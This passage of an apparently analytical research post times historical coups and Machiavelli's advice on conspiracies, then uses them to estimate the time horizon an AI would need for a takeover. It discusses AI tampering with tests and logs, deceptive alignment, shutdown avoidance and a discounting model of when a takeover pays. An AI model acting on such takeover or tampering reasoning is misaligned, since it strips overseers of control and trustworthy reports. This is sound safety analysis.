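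Before the soldiers attacked the president's residence in the middle of the night, they seem to have agreed on little more than the attack. The commission's *PRC Men Argued Over Chairmanship...Kromah Stars At TRC* reports testimony from G. V. Kromah, who became Doe's information minister, about what one of the soldiers, Abraham Kollie, had told him. In this account, the soldiers met in the mansion after the killing and asked each other what they were going to do. One demanded the leadership because he was due for promotion to second lieutenant. Another, Thomas Quiwonkpa, proposed Doe as a provisional chairman. They then freed some opposition politicians from a military prison, and three of these politicians wrote the speech in which Doe announced the takeover.

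This testimony is second-hand and was given decades after the event, but Walker's account fits it. He met Doe that morning and thought he was frightened and had not expected to be there.

The plot may have been a few weeks old. The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind Liberia's sudden upheaval* reported at the time that the government had arrested the opposition leaders for treason in March, after they called a general strike. Doe told the freed politicians that he and other soldiers had dug graves for them, according to the commission's *Doe Said Tolbert Had Dug Our Graves...Chea Cheapoo*. If the arrests or the graves prompted the plot, preparation took at most six weeks. However, Doe's story about the graves may be unreliable, because he had an obvious reason to present himself to these men as their rescuer.

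Tolbert's security services were looking for a plot among the wrong people. Clarke said they were investigating about six officers ranked from major to colonel. On the night of the coup, he and the head of the National Bureau of Investigation drove to the mansion and stood at a security booth by the entrance until it had succeeded. The head of the president's security service had not come to work that day. Major William Jebor and a team of elite commandos were also just outside, according to The Bush Chicken's *The US-trained Ranger William Jebor and the Liberian Coup That Wasn't*.

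Clarke said that he and Jebor tried to reverse the coup and failed. He later became Doe's director of police, so his account of his own loyalties calls for some caution. But the CIA's brief also reports that the coup was poorly organised and yet met almost no resistance. It is unclear whether the men outside were afraid, undecided or quietly pleased.

### Mali, 2012

Malian troops had been losing to separatist and Islamist fighters in the north since January 2012. Soldiers at Kati, a garrison town near the capital, Bamako, planned a protest march over the government's handling of the war. At about 13:00 on 21 March, the defence minister came to ask them to call it off. According to the Daily Herald's *How 1 US-trained soldier led an 'accidental coup' in Mali*, he talked down to them, his bodyguard fired into the air to push back the crowd, and a mutiny began.

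The soldiers emptied the armoury and set off to confront the president, Amadou Toumani Touré, who fled. By late afternoon about a hundred of them had reached the state television station. A cameraman who helped them said that for two hours nobody contacted them to ask what they wanted, and that they thought of a coup only then. Before dawn they announced that they had overthrown the government, with Captain Amadou Haya Sanogo as their leader. Execution took 16 or 17 hours from the minister's visit, or about 12 from the seizure of the television station.

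If this account is right, the first overt act came before the first agreement to overthrow the government, so the preparation time, as defined here, was negative.

*One Hippopotamus and Eight Blind Analysts* (Lecocq, Mann and colleagues, 2013) also describes the two hours' silence and calls the result an improvised coup. Its account is so close to the cameraman's that it may not be independent evidence. The soldiers also had a motive to play down any planning. Lieutenant Samba Timbo, one of their leaders, said that a coup was not their aim "at first", but a plotter would probably say the same.

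Other evidence points to improvisation, though. Sanogo had said goodbye to his family a few weeks earlier because he was about to leave for a training course abroad. Think Africa Press' *How CNRDR Took Control* points out that the mutineers had no statement ready and that their broadcast had sound problems. *Mali: Avoiding Escalation* (2012), by the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, concluded that careful planning was unlikely. But it also reports that a Malian security source confirmed the discovery of a plot by junior officers in 2010. Its account doesn't connect that plot to Sanogo, but the plot shows that the idea of a coup was not new to the junior ranks.

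By March 2012, few people in the army or the capital were willing to defend Touré. He had appointed 52 army and police generals, while all his predecessors together had appointed 18, according to a Malian press count that Crisis Group quotes. Rebels had wiped out a company that was short of ammunition. Civilians had complaints too. According to Whitehouse's *A Festival of Brigands* (2013), Touré dismissed a respected auditor-general who had reportedly exposed the scale of financial misconduct in government. A poll of 1,100 people in Bamako later found about 60 per cent satisfied with the coup.

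### Madagascar, 2025

Young people in Madagascar began demonstrating on 25 September 2025 over water and electricity cuts, and soon demanded that President Andry Rajoelina resign. The United Nations counted at least 22 dead, a figure the government disputed. On 11 October an army unit known as CAPSAT, under Colonel Michael Randrianirina, joined the protesters in the capital and refused orders to suppress the protests. BTI Blog's *Madagascar's Unfinished Revolution* (2025) describes this as the turning point and says it was unexpected.

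The next day, 12 October, CAPSAT claimed command of all the armed forces, and the defence minister accepted its choice of a new army chief, according to Africanews' *How events unfolded in Madagascar* (2025). Rajoelina fled. International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025) records that the National Assembly impeached him on 14 October and that Randrianirina announced immediately afterwards that his unit had taken power. The execution took three days if it ended with that announcement, or about one if the outcome was already settled on 12 October.

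None of these accounts describes a plot before the defection, but events would also have seemed "unexpected" to observers if a plot had been kept secret. Randrianirina had spent some months in prison from November 2023, accused of inciting mutiny, so his hostility to the president predated the protests. If the protests gave him the idea, he had at most 16 days to prepare.

Plotters usually win other officers' agreement in secret, before they act. CAPSAT won it in public, after it had acted, by urging the other security forces to disobey orders too, as McKinnon and Shorter (2025) reported at the time in *Madagascar unrest escalates into 'attempt to seize power'*. The gendarmerie followed. Luttwak would expect a three-day delay to favour the government, but this government kept losing support, as the crowds in the streets showed. Officers also had a precedent, since the same unit had helped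 Rajoelina himself seize power in 2009, according to Daily Sabah's *Madagascar leader accuses elite military unit of attempted coup* (2025).

| Coup | Evidence of earlier plotting | Execution | Weakness already there | How long the new rulers lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia 1980 | Some agreement before the attack, perhaps weeks old | About 7 hours | Security chiefs and commandos who stood by | Ten years and five months |
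| Mali 2012 | None by these mutineers; a separate plot in 2010 | 12–17 hours | A defeated army and an unpopular president | Three weeks in formal power |
| Madagascar 2025 | None, apart from the accusation of 2023 | 1–3 days | Mass protests and security forces ready to defect | Still in power in February 2026 |

### Skipped, or done by other people?

One reading of these cases is that plotters can skip the preparation when the state's soldiers and officials will no longer do much to keep the government in office. Another is that preparation always happens, but people other than the plotters can do it, for reasons unrelated to any coup.

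Mali fits the second reading well. The planned march had already brought angry soldiers together, their barracks was a few miles from the palace, and the minister's visit gave them an occasion to act. The soldiers needed little information about who would resist, because hardly anyone did. Years of favouritism and two months of defeat had already created the conditions that Luttwak thinks plotters must create themselves. The merger of the South Korean security organisations is an even clearer case, because it left Chun with an organisation that was ready to use.

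But this reading is too broad. Earlier events contribute to every successful coup, and if they all count as preparation, the word just means "causes". Mali's new generals accepted their promotions for the rank and the pay, and Madagascar's protesters wanted water and electricity. Both groups would have done the same if nobody had thought of a coup, so by the test applied earlier to careers, none of this was preparation.

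A different weakness of the first reading is that people tend to discover how hollow a state was only after it falls. Foreign observers, including Whitehouse by his own admission, widely thought of Mali as a stable democracy. There were warning signs, such as an international health fund's suspension of aid in 2010 over embezzlement, but many governments survive worse scandals. The same problem arises with Liberia, whose security services were alert enough to be investigating majors and colonels and had men at the gate on the night of the coup. Nobody could easily have known beforehand that those men would stand and wait.

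When soldiers mutiny without a plan and the rest of the army still obeys the government, the event usually ends as a mutiny and never enters a coup dataset. Anyone who looks only at the mutinies that brought down a president will therefore overestimate how often improvisation works. A fair estimate would need a list of mutinies in which the soldiers could have gone on to seize power, including those where they tried and failed.

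On balance the first reading is better, though nobody can simply choose to skip the preparation. Doe could not choose whether Tolbert's guards would be passive, and Sanogo did not arrange for the president to run away. Luttwak's claim about prior agreements is probably wrong for Mali and uncertain for Madagascar, but it holds up much better for governments that armed people are still willing to defend. An improviser may need to plan only a few hours ahead, but he must be close to power when a government fails, which may not happen in his lifetime.

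### How long do improvised governments last?

A government that comes from an improvised coup can last, even if nobody settled beforehand who would govern or how. The CIA's brief described Doe and his advisers as apparently overwhelmed, in a capital that was about to run out of rice, but Doe remained in power until a rival faction killed him in September 1990.

On 6 April 2012, Sanogo's junta signed an agreement to give up power, and a civilian interim president took the oath on 12 April. Formally, the junta had held power for more than seven days but less than one month, the threshold that Marshall and Marshall use. Its influence lasted much longer. That December, soldiers arrested the prime minister and took him to Sanogo, and the prime minister then resigned. In August 2013, the interim government promoted Sanogo from captain to four-star general.

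The neighbours' responses may explain more of this difference than poor planning does. The Economic Community of West African States closed its members' borders with landlocked Mali and froze the country's accounts at the regional central bank. A junta that had prepared for years would have faced the same pressure. Madagascar's rulers had an easier start. The African Union suspended the country, but the Southern African Development Community did not, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *The Madagascar upheaval*. The paper also says it is doubtful that Randrianirina will leave office within two years. ADF's *Madagascar Faces Uncertain Future Under Military Rule* (2026) reports that October's jubilation had given way to a more sober mood by February.

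Coup datasets do not mark which coups were improvised, so nobody can calculate an average from them, or estimate one from three cases that range from three weeks to ten years. The cases do show that leaving the leadership unsettled can cause trouble much later. In November 1985 Quiwonkpa, who had proposed Doe as a provisional chairman, led a coup against him, and soldiers loyal to Doe killed Quiwonkpa within days.

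## Why do conspirators not prepare for longer?

Doe, Quiwonkpa and their fellow soldiers could have settled who would lead Liberia before they attacked the president's mansion. Almost any group of plotters could use another month to win over one more regiment or agree on a government. More time and more members make the coup more likely to succeed once it begins, but they also make it more likely that someone reveals the plot before then.

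### Machiavelli on telling people late

Niccolò Machiavelli wrote about this five centuries ago in a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*, available in English as *Of Conspiracies* from Standard Ebooks. He had been suspected of conspiracy himself in 1513, when the Medici, who ruled Florence, had him arrested and tortured because two plotters had his name on a list.

Machiavelli thinks the worst dangers of a conspiracy come before the deed, when members may inform, talk carelessly or give themselves away by their behaviour. The day before he was due to kill Nero, one Roman plotter made his will, freed his slaves and had bandages prepared, and a freedman guessed what he was planning. During the deed, plotters may lose their nerve or have to change the plan at short notice. Afterwards, they have to fear a surviving son or brother, or a people who loved the dead ruler.

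Machiavelli says that once more than three or four people know of a plot, the secret will come out. His remedy is to tell the others only at the moment of action, when they have no time to inform. When some of the Persian nobleman Darius's fellow plotters asked for time to think, Darius told them to go with him at once or he would denounce them all. Machiavelli claims that everyone who worked this way succeeded, which is hard to believe, because a leader whose friends refused to join at the last moment would probably not have appeared in the histories he read.

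The advice also suits an assassination better than a coup, because a coup usually requires many people to agree beforehand. Modern plotters can follow it only in part. Noh Sang-won told two South Korean officers about their roles about six hours before martial law, and the trainees in Benin may have learned of the coup only when they received their orders.

Conspirators who learn their part at the last moment have less chance to betray it, but they are also more likely to do it badly, as one of Machiavelli's own examples shows. In Florence in 1478, the Pazzi family and their allies planned to kill Lorenzo and Giuliano de' Medici at a banquet. More than fifty people knew of the plan and nobody gave it away, which Machiavelli treats as close to a miracle. When the plotters heard that Giuliano would not be at the banquet, they moved the killing to the cathedral. One of the chosen killers refused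 to commit murder in a church. His replacements had no time to steel themselves, and Lorenzo survived.

### Members multiplied by months

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each member of a plot has a 1 per cent chance per month of giving it away, by informing, boasting or leaving papers on a desk. The probability that a plot with *n* members stays secret for *t* months is then 0.99<sup>*n* × *t*</sup>.

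| Members | Months | Members × months | Chance of staying secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 120 | 30% |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 74% |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 70% |
| Growing steadily from 0 to 10 | 12 | 60 | 55% |

Secrecy depends only on the number of members multiplied by the preparation time, so halving either has the same effect. The last row uses an average of five members because those who join late have fewer months in which to talk.

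So far the model gives plotters no reason to prepare at all. For that it needs a second quantity, the chance that the execution works if the plot is still secret. Suppose that this chance rises with preparation for a group of ten, quickly at first and then slowly. Multiplying it by the chance of secrecy gives the overall chance of success:

| Preparation | Chance of winning if still secret | Overall, with a 1% monthly leak rate | Overall, with a 0.1% monthly leak rate |
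|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 3 months | 40% | 30% | 39% |
| 6 months | 70% | 38% | 66% |
| 12 months | 80% | 24% | 71% |
| 24 months | 85% | 8% | 67% |

Of these five options, six months is best at the higher leak rate and twelve months at the lower one, although the plotters have the same work to do in both cases.

Real leaks are surely less regular than this. About 200 officers attended the Cascais meeting, fifty days before the Portuguese coup. If each had a 1 per cent chance per month of giving the plot away, it would have had about a 4 per cent chance of staying secret until the night of the coup. The captains may have been very lucky, but more likely they leaked much less often or the government made poor use of what it heard. A leak does not always stop a plot. Khrushchev heard about the plot against him in September 1964 but still went on holiday, and the plot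 succeeded.

Much of the risk may also come from asking people to join, and less from waiting once they have agreed. Machiavelli points out that telling a discontented man about a plot gives him something to sell, and so a way to become contented. Tejero's 1978 plan collapsed within days because two of the officers who heard it reported it. If each person approached has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the plot, and nobody who joins ever talks, a plot that approaches ten people has an 82 per cent chance of staying secret, whether it then lasts three months or twelve. In that case the need for secrecy would limit the size of plots much more than their length.

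### Can Grimes's leak rates apply to coups?

The best-known model of this kind comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to show that enormous hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out. He assumes that conspirators generally try to keep the secret, that a single leak from any of them exposes everything, and that leaks happen independently and at random. He leaves out discovery by outsiders. If each of *N* conspirators has a probability *p* of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is

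φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

and the chance of exposure within *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*).

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, an American mass surveillance programme (30,000 people, six years). Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis (6,700 people, 25 years). The third was misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory (500 people, six years). He assumed each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. This gives about 4 leaks per million people per year for the first two and 245 per million for the third.

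Three days after publication, a reader writing as nmrqip (2016) pointed out an error in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Some of Grimes's curves showed a secret becoming less likely to have come out as time passed, which is impossible. His formula applied the membership on the last day to the whole period. In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced it with an integral that adds up the risk as the membership changes. He kept his conclusions, which concerned conspiracies of constant size. But coup plots usually grow, so the error would matter for them. For the growing plot in the first table, it would give a 30 per cent chance of secrecy instead of 55 per cent.

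The corrected formula still has a problem. It uses φ as the expected number of leaks per year, but φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. Even a million conspirators would therefore have at most an 8 per cent chance of exposure in their first month, and that chance would take about three years to reach 95 per cent. The largest versions of the four hoaxes that Grimes tests all reach 95 per cent after 3.15 to 3.70 years, although one has over 300,000 more participants than another. Most coup plots would end before the formula gave them much chance of exposure.

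The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that three exposed conspiracies reveal little about those never exposed, and that Grimes counts whole staffs, most of whom knew nothing. He also notes that none of the three whistleblowers had been a conspirator. Grimes concedes that his choice of cases may bias *p* upwards. He deliberately overcounts the participants because that lowers *p* and so favours the conspirators. That is reasonable when arguing against claims that the moon landings were faked, but it makes the rates too low for a group in which every member knows the secret.

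Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, adds that such arguments can't rule out small conspiracies that don't need to recruit. The 1970 coup in Oman may have been one, but most coup plotters have to recruit.

If Grimes's rates held for coups, ten plotters would have less than a 0.3 per cent chance of exposure in a year, yet about a quarter of the events in the Cline Center's data ended as conspiracies. The people in Grimes's three cases mostly risked their careers by talking, whereas a coup plotter who informs may escape a firing squad and win a promotion. Grimes's model also excludes discovery by outsiders, and governments pay people to look for coup plots.

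Plotters have an advantage over participants in a hoax because they need secrecy only until they act. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, makes this point about conspiracies in general. Coup datasets can't provide a better leak rate because they don't record how many people were in a plot or when it began.

### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish plotters of 2016 seem to have acted early because they thought the government had found them out. The government blames followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric who lived in the United States and denied any part in the attempt. In *Repression or recovery?* (March 2017), the British House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that individual followers took part, but that the evidence about Gülen and his movement as a whole was inconclusive. Most of what follows about the preparation comes from Turkish prosecutors, who relied partly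 on anonymous witnesses.

The main indictment dates the start of planning to 9 November 2015, eight days after a general election, when a suspect rented a three-storey villa in Ankara. That would make the preparation 249 days long. Karakas and Acil's *2016 coup plans started shortly after Nov. 2015 polls* reports that police later found the fingerprints of a naval officer, an alleged leader, in the villa. But the fingerprints don't show when he visited, and the suspect may have rented the villa for another reason.

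The evidence for July is more specific. A secret witness described a meeting at the villa on 6 July at which five officers and about ten civilians discussed who would do what. Hürriyet Daily News' *Failed coup attempt planned a week before July 15, indictment reveals* describes another meeting in Ankara on 8 July, about seizing President Erdoğan. Hürriyet Daily News' *30 civilians among directors of coup attempt at key air base* reports that prosecutors also pointed to 19 June, when somebody switched off the cameras in an air base cafeteria. The preparation took between a week and eight months, depending on which event marks the start.

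A second secret witness said the coup would take place on either 15 or 22 July. The plotters may already have felt time was short. *Turkey's Failed Coup* describes an operation against army officers on 9 July and an expected purge of about 1,000 alleged Gülenists.

By most accounts, the coup was supposed to begin at 3:00 on 16 July. On the afternoon of the 15th, the intelligence service received a warning, and its head, Hakan Fidan, went to see the army's top commanders. Prosecutors claimed that Lieutenant General İlhan Talu saw them together and ordered an earlier start, Benli reports in *Coup soldier ordered earlier mobilization after intel chief meeting*. Talu denied this and said he had locked himself in his office throughout, according to Daily Sabah (2017).

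The first secret witness said the order to start came at 20:00. At about 21:00 a general told the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, that the operation had begun, according to Anadolu Agency's summary of the air base indictment. (The general later said he had been forced at gunpoint.) Soldiers entered army headquarters at 21:23. By 22:00, when the Turkish Foreign Ministry's account begins, the coup was visible in the streets. The plotters therefore started five to seven hours early, depending on which of these events counts as the start.

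Al-Monitor (2016), whose correspondent was in Ankara that night, reports that the coup started six hours early and argues that the haste made the plotters look incompetent. *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (@trbrtc and @hasavrat, 2016), a translation of messages from a group of officers in Istanbul, is consistent with this. The group's first message was sent at 21:15, after the operation had begun. At 21:34 one officer reported that he had not left yet. At 22:09 another wanted the commander of the First Army arrested immediately, and the arrest was still being requested at 22:44. The early start also meant that the soldiers appeared on a summer Friday evening, when far more people were awake to resist them than at three in the morning.

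The plotters might not have done any better at 3:00, though, because the commanders had been warned by the evening and would have had several more hours to find them. Machiavelli advises rulers to hide their knowledge of a plot until they are strong enough to crush it, because conspirators who see they have been detected "are driven forward by necessity and will stick at nothing".

According to the Foreign Ministry, the government had the attack under control at about 8:00, about eleven hours after the conversation in Akar's office. Anadolu Agency counts almost 22 hours, from 22:00 until loyal forces had suppressed the attempt at army headquarters. Eleven hours is the better estimate of the execution time, because the plotters at headquarters had no realistic chance of governing after 8:00.

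Critics of the government dispute when it first learned of the plot. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Military, intel chiefs met for 6 hours the day before coup attempt* repeats a Turkish columnist's report that Akar and Fidan had a six-hour meeting on 14 July. The two men may have been discussing other matters, but if they knew of the plot, it had stopped being secret a day before the plotters noticed.

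The change of hour itself is less doubtful. Alaturka's *Turkey coup plotter says attempt made ahead of schedule* reports that a captured officer who had helped to occupy the state broadcaster also said the attempt came ahead of schedule. Captured officers have reasons to say what their captors want, but the government had little obvious to gain from inventing this detail.

### Readiness and exposure

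In Turkey the plotters cut their preparation short by a few hours. In Egypt the Free Officers acted two or three years before Nasser had expected them to be ready, because they feared that the palace was on to them. They prepared until they thought they had run out of time, which may have been well before they had finished preparing.

Preparation can also last longer than the work requires. The Libyan officers were apparently ready to act in March 1969, but a concert interfered, and they took power in September. Machiavelli describes Roman officers who plotted against the city of Capua without hurrying because they believed their legions would stay there. They acted when the consul began to move one legion away.

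The recorded preparation time is therefore a compromise between the need to be ready and the risk of discovery. It often includes some waiting, so it isn't the minimum time the work requires. Plotters with a lower risk of discovery could take longer over the same work, while those with a higher risk would have to hurry or choose a plan that needs fewer people. An AI system might face a very different risk, so we can't simply assume it would prepare for as many months as human plotters did.

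## Why does the argument about AI takeover need a time horizon?

Coup plotters care about what happens after the coup. An officer who risks a firing squad wants to govern, or at least to do well under the new government, and both take longer than the coup. We can't assume that an AI system has goals that extend that far. Its developers may have trained it for jobs that end in ten minutes, and it may have none that extend beyond the job.

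People who worry about AI takeover usually argue that it hardly matters what a misaligned AI wants, because power is useful for almost anything. With the part about time spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI cares about some outcome in the world.
2. Power would help it to bring that outcome about.
3. Seizing power takes time, and so does using it.
4. So the AI has this reason to seize power only if it cares about outcomes at least that far ahead.

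Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, calls this condition an "adequate temporal horizon". The AI must care about consequences far enough ahead for it to take over successfully and then use its new power for what it wanted. If seizing power takes time *S* and using it takes time *U*, the AI's goal horizon must be at least *S* + *U*.

Carlsmith's example is someone who has to fetch coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world won't help them if it takes longer than that. Even a four-minute takeover wouldn't help if getting the coffee then took another two minutes. An AI that wanted power for its own sake would only need to look as far ahead as *S*, but he considers such AIs much less central to the worry.

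### How far ahead would an AI care?

Carlsmith admits that this is generally a weak point in the classic argument, which he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who often assume that an AI will care about the entire future. The usual reason for expecting AIs to have goals is that people want them to get things done, such as making money over the next year. That supports a goal horizon of only about a year.

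In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that he sees no strong commercial case for AIs with unlimited horizons. Many useful tasks are short. An AI with ten minutes to finish some code might benefit from hacking into extra computers but lack the time. But other tasks, like managing a retirement portfolio or helping a company grow for five years, seem to need a longer horizon.

An AI could also end up with a longer horizon than its developers intended. Carlsmith's example is an AI trained to be harmless that interprets this as minimising harm even in the distant future. Similarly, a commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* pointed out that developers will train AIs to care about the law and ordinary ethics, which have no end date. But the effect on an AI's horizon depends on how it understands them. "Do not harm anyone" can be a rule about what the AI does now, which gives it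 no reason to seize power. If the AI wants to minimise harm over all time, its horizon is unlimited and power would be very useful to it.

### The case for short-term AI

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that most of the value of AI would come from systems with short-term goals. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI would one day far outperform people in many fields. But they argued that a misaligned AI with long-term goals would face humans aided by powerful short-term AIs, much as a company run entirely by AI might compete with one that had a human chief executive and AI engineers. In their view, humans would lose control only if long-term AIs were far more useful than short-term ones in several important fields.

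Barak and Edelman doubted this partly because of how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a reward for good results. If the reward comes only after many steps, and any step can lead to a dead end, the system rarely gets a reward to learn from. With a 1 per cent chance of a dead end at each step (an invented figure), an attempt of a hundred steps would reach its reward 37 per cent of the time, and one of a thousand steps about once in 23,000 tries. They therefore expected developers to keep training powerful systems on short-term objectives.

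They argued that a system trained this way should not acquire a long-term goal unless the goal is connected with doing well on the short-term objective. Suppose an AI that writes code also writes the tests for its own future code. It could write a faulty test, accept a low score today and get high scores from then on. But if its training rewarded each task separately, it never gained from that kind of sacrifice.

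Their other reason was that the world is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one over a few days, but over a few months neither does much better than the historical average. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. They cited Swedish army entrance tests, on which future chief executives and politicians scored lower than people who entered some professions with shorter-term decisions, such as medicine.

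The Swedish data are weak evidence that intelligence is of little use in planning, because companies may choose their leaders badly, or for experience and charm. The point about prediction is better, but it limits how far ahead an AI can usefully plan, not how far ahead it can care about outcomes. One commenter on the essay noted that an AI with no advantage in long, complicated plans would make short ones, such as breaking into computer networks.

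### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments under the essay. He agreed that AIs would probably be best at short, well-defined tasks, and thought that deliberately keeping them to such tasks could delay the danger significantly, though not indefinitely. He mainly objected that Barak and Edelman had considered only one source of long-term goals (developers who want long-term planners), and he described two others.

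The first begins with a short-term task. A company wants good code, so it runs what the AI writes and rewards the AI based on what users report in the first hour. This rewards good code, but also code that hides errors, fakes user reports or alters the logs. Some weeks later, the company discovers the tampering and trains the AI on those examples, labelled as bad behaviour. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would later discover. In the second case, it has to care about what people will find out in a few weeks. If the company keeps correcting whatever it eventually catches, the AI's goal horizon can keep getting longer without anyone intending it.

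The same thing can happen without retraining on the bad examples. If 95 per cent of a company's AIs have short-term goals and tamper carelessly, while 5 per cent have long-term goals and behave well for now, the company will keep the 5 per cent. Christiano put the chance of a significant tampering problem at 40 per cent if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022, and called this a wild guess.

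The second source is deceptive alignment. An AI that happened to acquire a long-term goal during training would have a reason to score well, so that further training would not change that goal. Almost any long-term goal would therefore produce good scores, while very few short-term goals would. He thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

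Edelman answered that companies would notice tampering and stop it, because a dishonest AI, like a dishonest accountant, hurts its employer first. He also thought deceptive alignment would refute the essay only if it happened extremely consistently, because otherwise people would still have powerful short-term AIs on their side. Christiano accepted that occasional deception would be much less dangerous, but said developers who couldn't tell which AIs were deceptive might select deceptive ones by accident.

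Edelman's answer works only if the honest AIs stay honest, and Christiano's argument seems stronger on this point. People who can't check the work themselves would need AIs to monitor other AIs, and the monitors might have the same faults. Many short-term AIs could also tamper with human oversight at the same time, each to finish its own task. People might then lose control even though none of the AIs cared about next week, so a deliberate takeover requires an adequate horizon, but some other disasters do not. Christiano thought takeover unlikely, putting the chance at 10 to 20 per cent.

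### What has changed since 2022

When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. This premise is now out of date, because developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents that complete far longer software tasks than any system could in 2022. AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, moved its forecasts earlier in 2026, partly because of new task-horizon data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. One of its forecasters changed their estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

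This weakens the claim that long tasks are too hard to train for, but it shows much less about what AIs want, since an AI that can do longer tasks need not have longer-term goals. Barak and Edelman also counted programming as short-term work, because other people can judge the finished software immediately, and they expected AI to do it very well. Their doubts were about strategies whose results take years to appear. Those are harder to test, since nobody can yet say how a ten-year plan written by a recent AI will turn out.

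Christiano's premise that AIs would tamper with how people measure their work has held up fairly well. Developers have found coding agents that cheat to pass tests. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an older example of an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and put a bucket over its head. He doubts that such failures in very simple systems will grow into catastrophic ones. He asked GPT-4o, a language model already far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question is limited evidence of what it would do after heavy training on results. None of these examples tests the more worrying part of Christiano's story, in which correcting the tampering lengthens the AI's goal horizon.

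### Discounting and the cost of power

So far a goal horizon has been a cut-off, with the AI caring fully about everything before it and not at all about anything after it. An agent might instead care a little less about each later moment. Reinforcement learning researchers often represent this with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps in the future counts γ<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as the same reward now, so a stream of rewards *R*<sub>0</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub> and so on is worth

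*V* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + γ*R*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*R*<sub>2</sub> + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI under human control gets 1 unit a day of whatever it wants. A successful takeover would give it 10 units a day forever, but it gets nothing during the attempt and nothing ever again if the attempt fails. If the takeover needs *T* days and succeeds with probability *q*, it is worth attempting when 10*q*γ<sup>*T*</sup> is greater than 1, where γ is the AI's daily discount factor.

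| Discount per day | Longest takeover worth attempting, if certain to succeed | Longest takeover worth attempting, with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (γ = 0.9) | 21 days | 15 days |
| 1% (γ = 0.99) | 229 days | 160 days |

An AI that discounts like this has no fixed horizon. The longest takeover it would consider also depends on how much it would gain and how likely it is to win.

Alexander Turner and colleagues used discounting of this kind in 2021 to prove the best-known mathematical results on power-seeking. They showed that, for any discount factor γ below 1, an agent's best policy tends to keep its options open, meaning that at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards favour this as favour the opposite. Being shut down removes nearly all options, so such agents would tend to avoid it. But as Thorstad explains, Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would go on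 to take resources from others, and only when γ is close to 1, so that the agents hardly discount the future. He argues that the theorems don't support this conjecture very well either.

Thorstad's broader objection is that power can be useful to an AI without being worth every sacrifice. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Time can be one of the things an AI would have to give up. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who wants to spend the next week with their family and also to make one paperclip. If taking over the world to guarantee the paperclip means a month away from home, they will probably stay at home.

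Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that agents seek power. His agents move through a decision tree and value only the final outcome. They prefer positions from which they can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and may make sacrifices or take risks to reach them. If an agent values failure at 0, near-absolute power at 1 and its best peaceful option at 0.3, it should attempt a takeover that has up to a 70 per cent chance of failing. If it values the peaceful option at 0.95, it should accept at most a 5 per cent risk. Tarsney therefore thinks that his results are much more predictive for AIs with a good chance of near-absolute power than for AIs in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices.

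Tarsney's agents don't discount the future, so they value an outcome the same whether it comes after three decisions or three thousand. A deadline can still matter if the time is part of the outcome. "Coffee by 9:05" and "coffee by 9:10" are then different outcomes, and an AI that takes over the world at 9:07 can no longer bring about the first.

### The missing number

None of these writers estimates how many hours, months or years an AI would have to care about. Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to need "a decent amount of patience". Barak and Edelman define a long-term goal as one with a horizon similar to that of taking over the world, so their definition can't be used to work out how long a takeover would take. Their examples of what a takeover might involve, such as founding companies, winning election campaigns and building secret laboratories, suggest years. In Turner's model,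 a time step could last a second or a decade.

There may be no single time horizon that is safe for every AI. Carlsmith wrote in a 2021 report, which he quotes in the comments on his 2024 essay, that the length of time "short enough to be safe" can depend on what an AI can do in that time. But even a rough figure would be useful. For example, if seizing and using power took years, developers could rule out most deliberate takeovers by building AIs that care only about the next week, provided such limits don't fail as easily as Christiano thinks.

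No AI has ever taken over the world, so any estimate of how long a takeover would take has to rely on comparisons. Wars of conquest are a poor comparison because the winner usually starts with an army about as large as the loser's. In a coup, a small group inside a state takes control of institutions that could easily crush it, which is closer to the position of an AI working inside companies and governments. Historians also know roughly how long many coups took, but the length depends on whether preparation is counted. The 1974 coup in Portugal took 19 hours to carry out, after 227 days of preparation.

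## Which phase would set the horizon an AI needs?

A Portuguese officer who cared only about the next two days would have had no reason to drive to the captains' meeting at Alcáçovas in September 1973, but he might well have joined a rebel column on the night of 24 April 1974. By then other people had done more than seven months of work, and the result was less than a day away. Whether a short-sighted AI would attempt a takeover likewise depends on how much work is left when it gets the chance.

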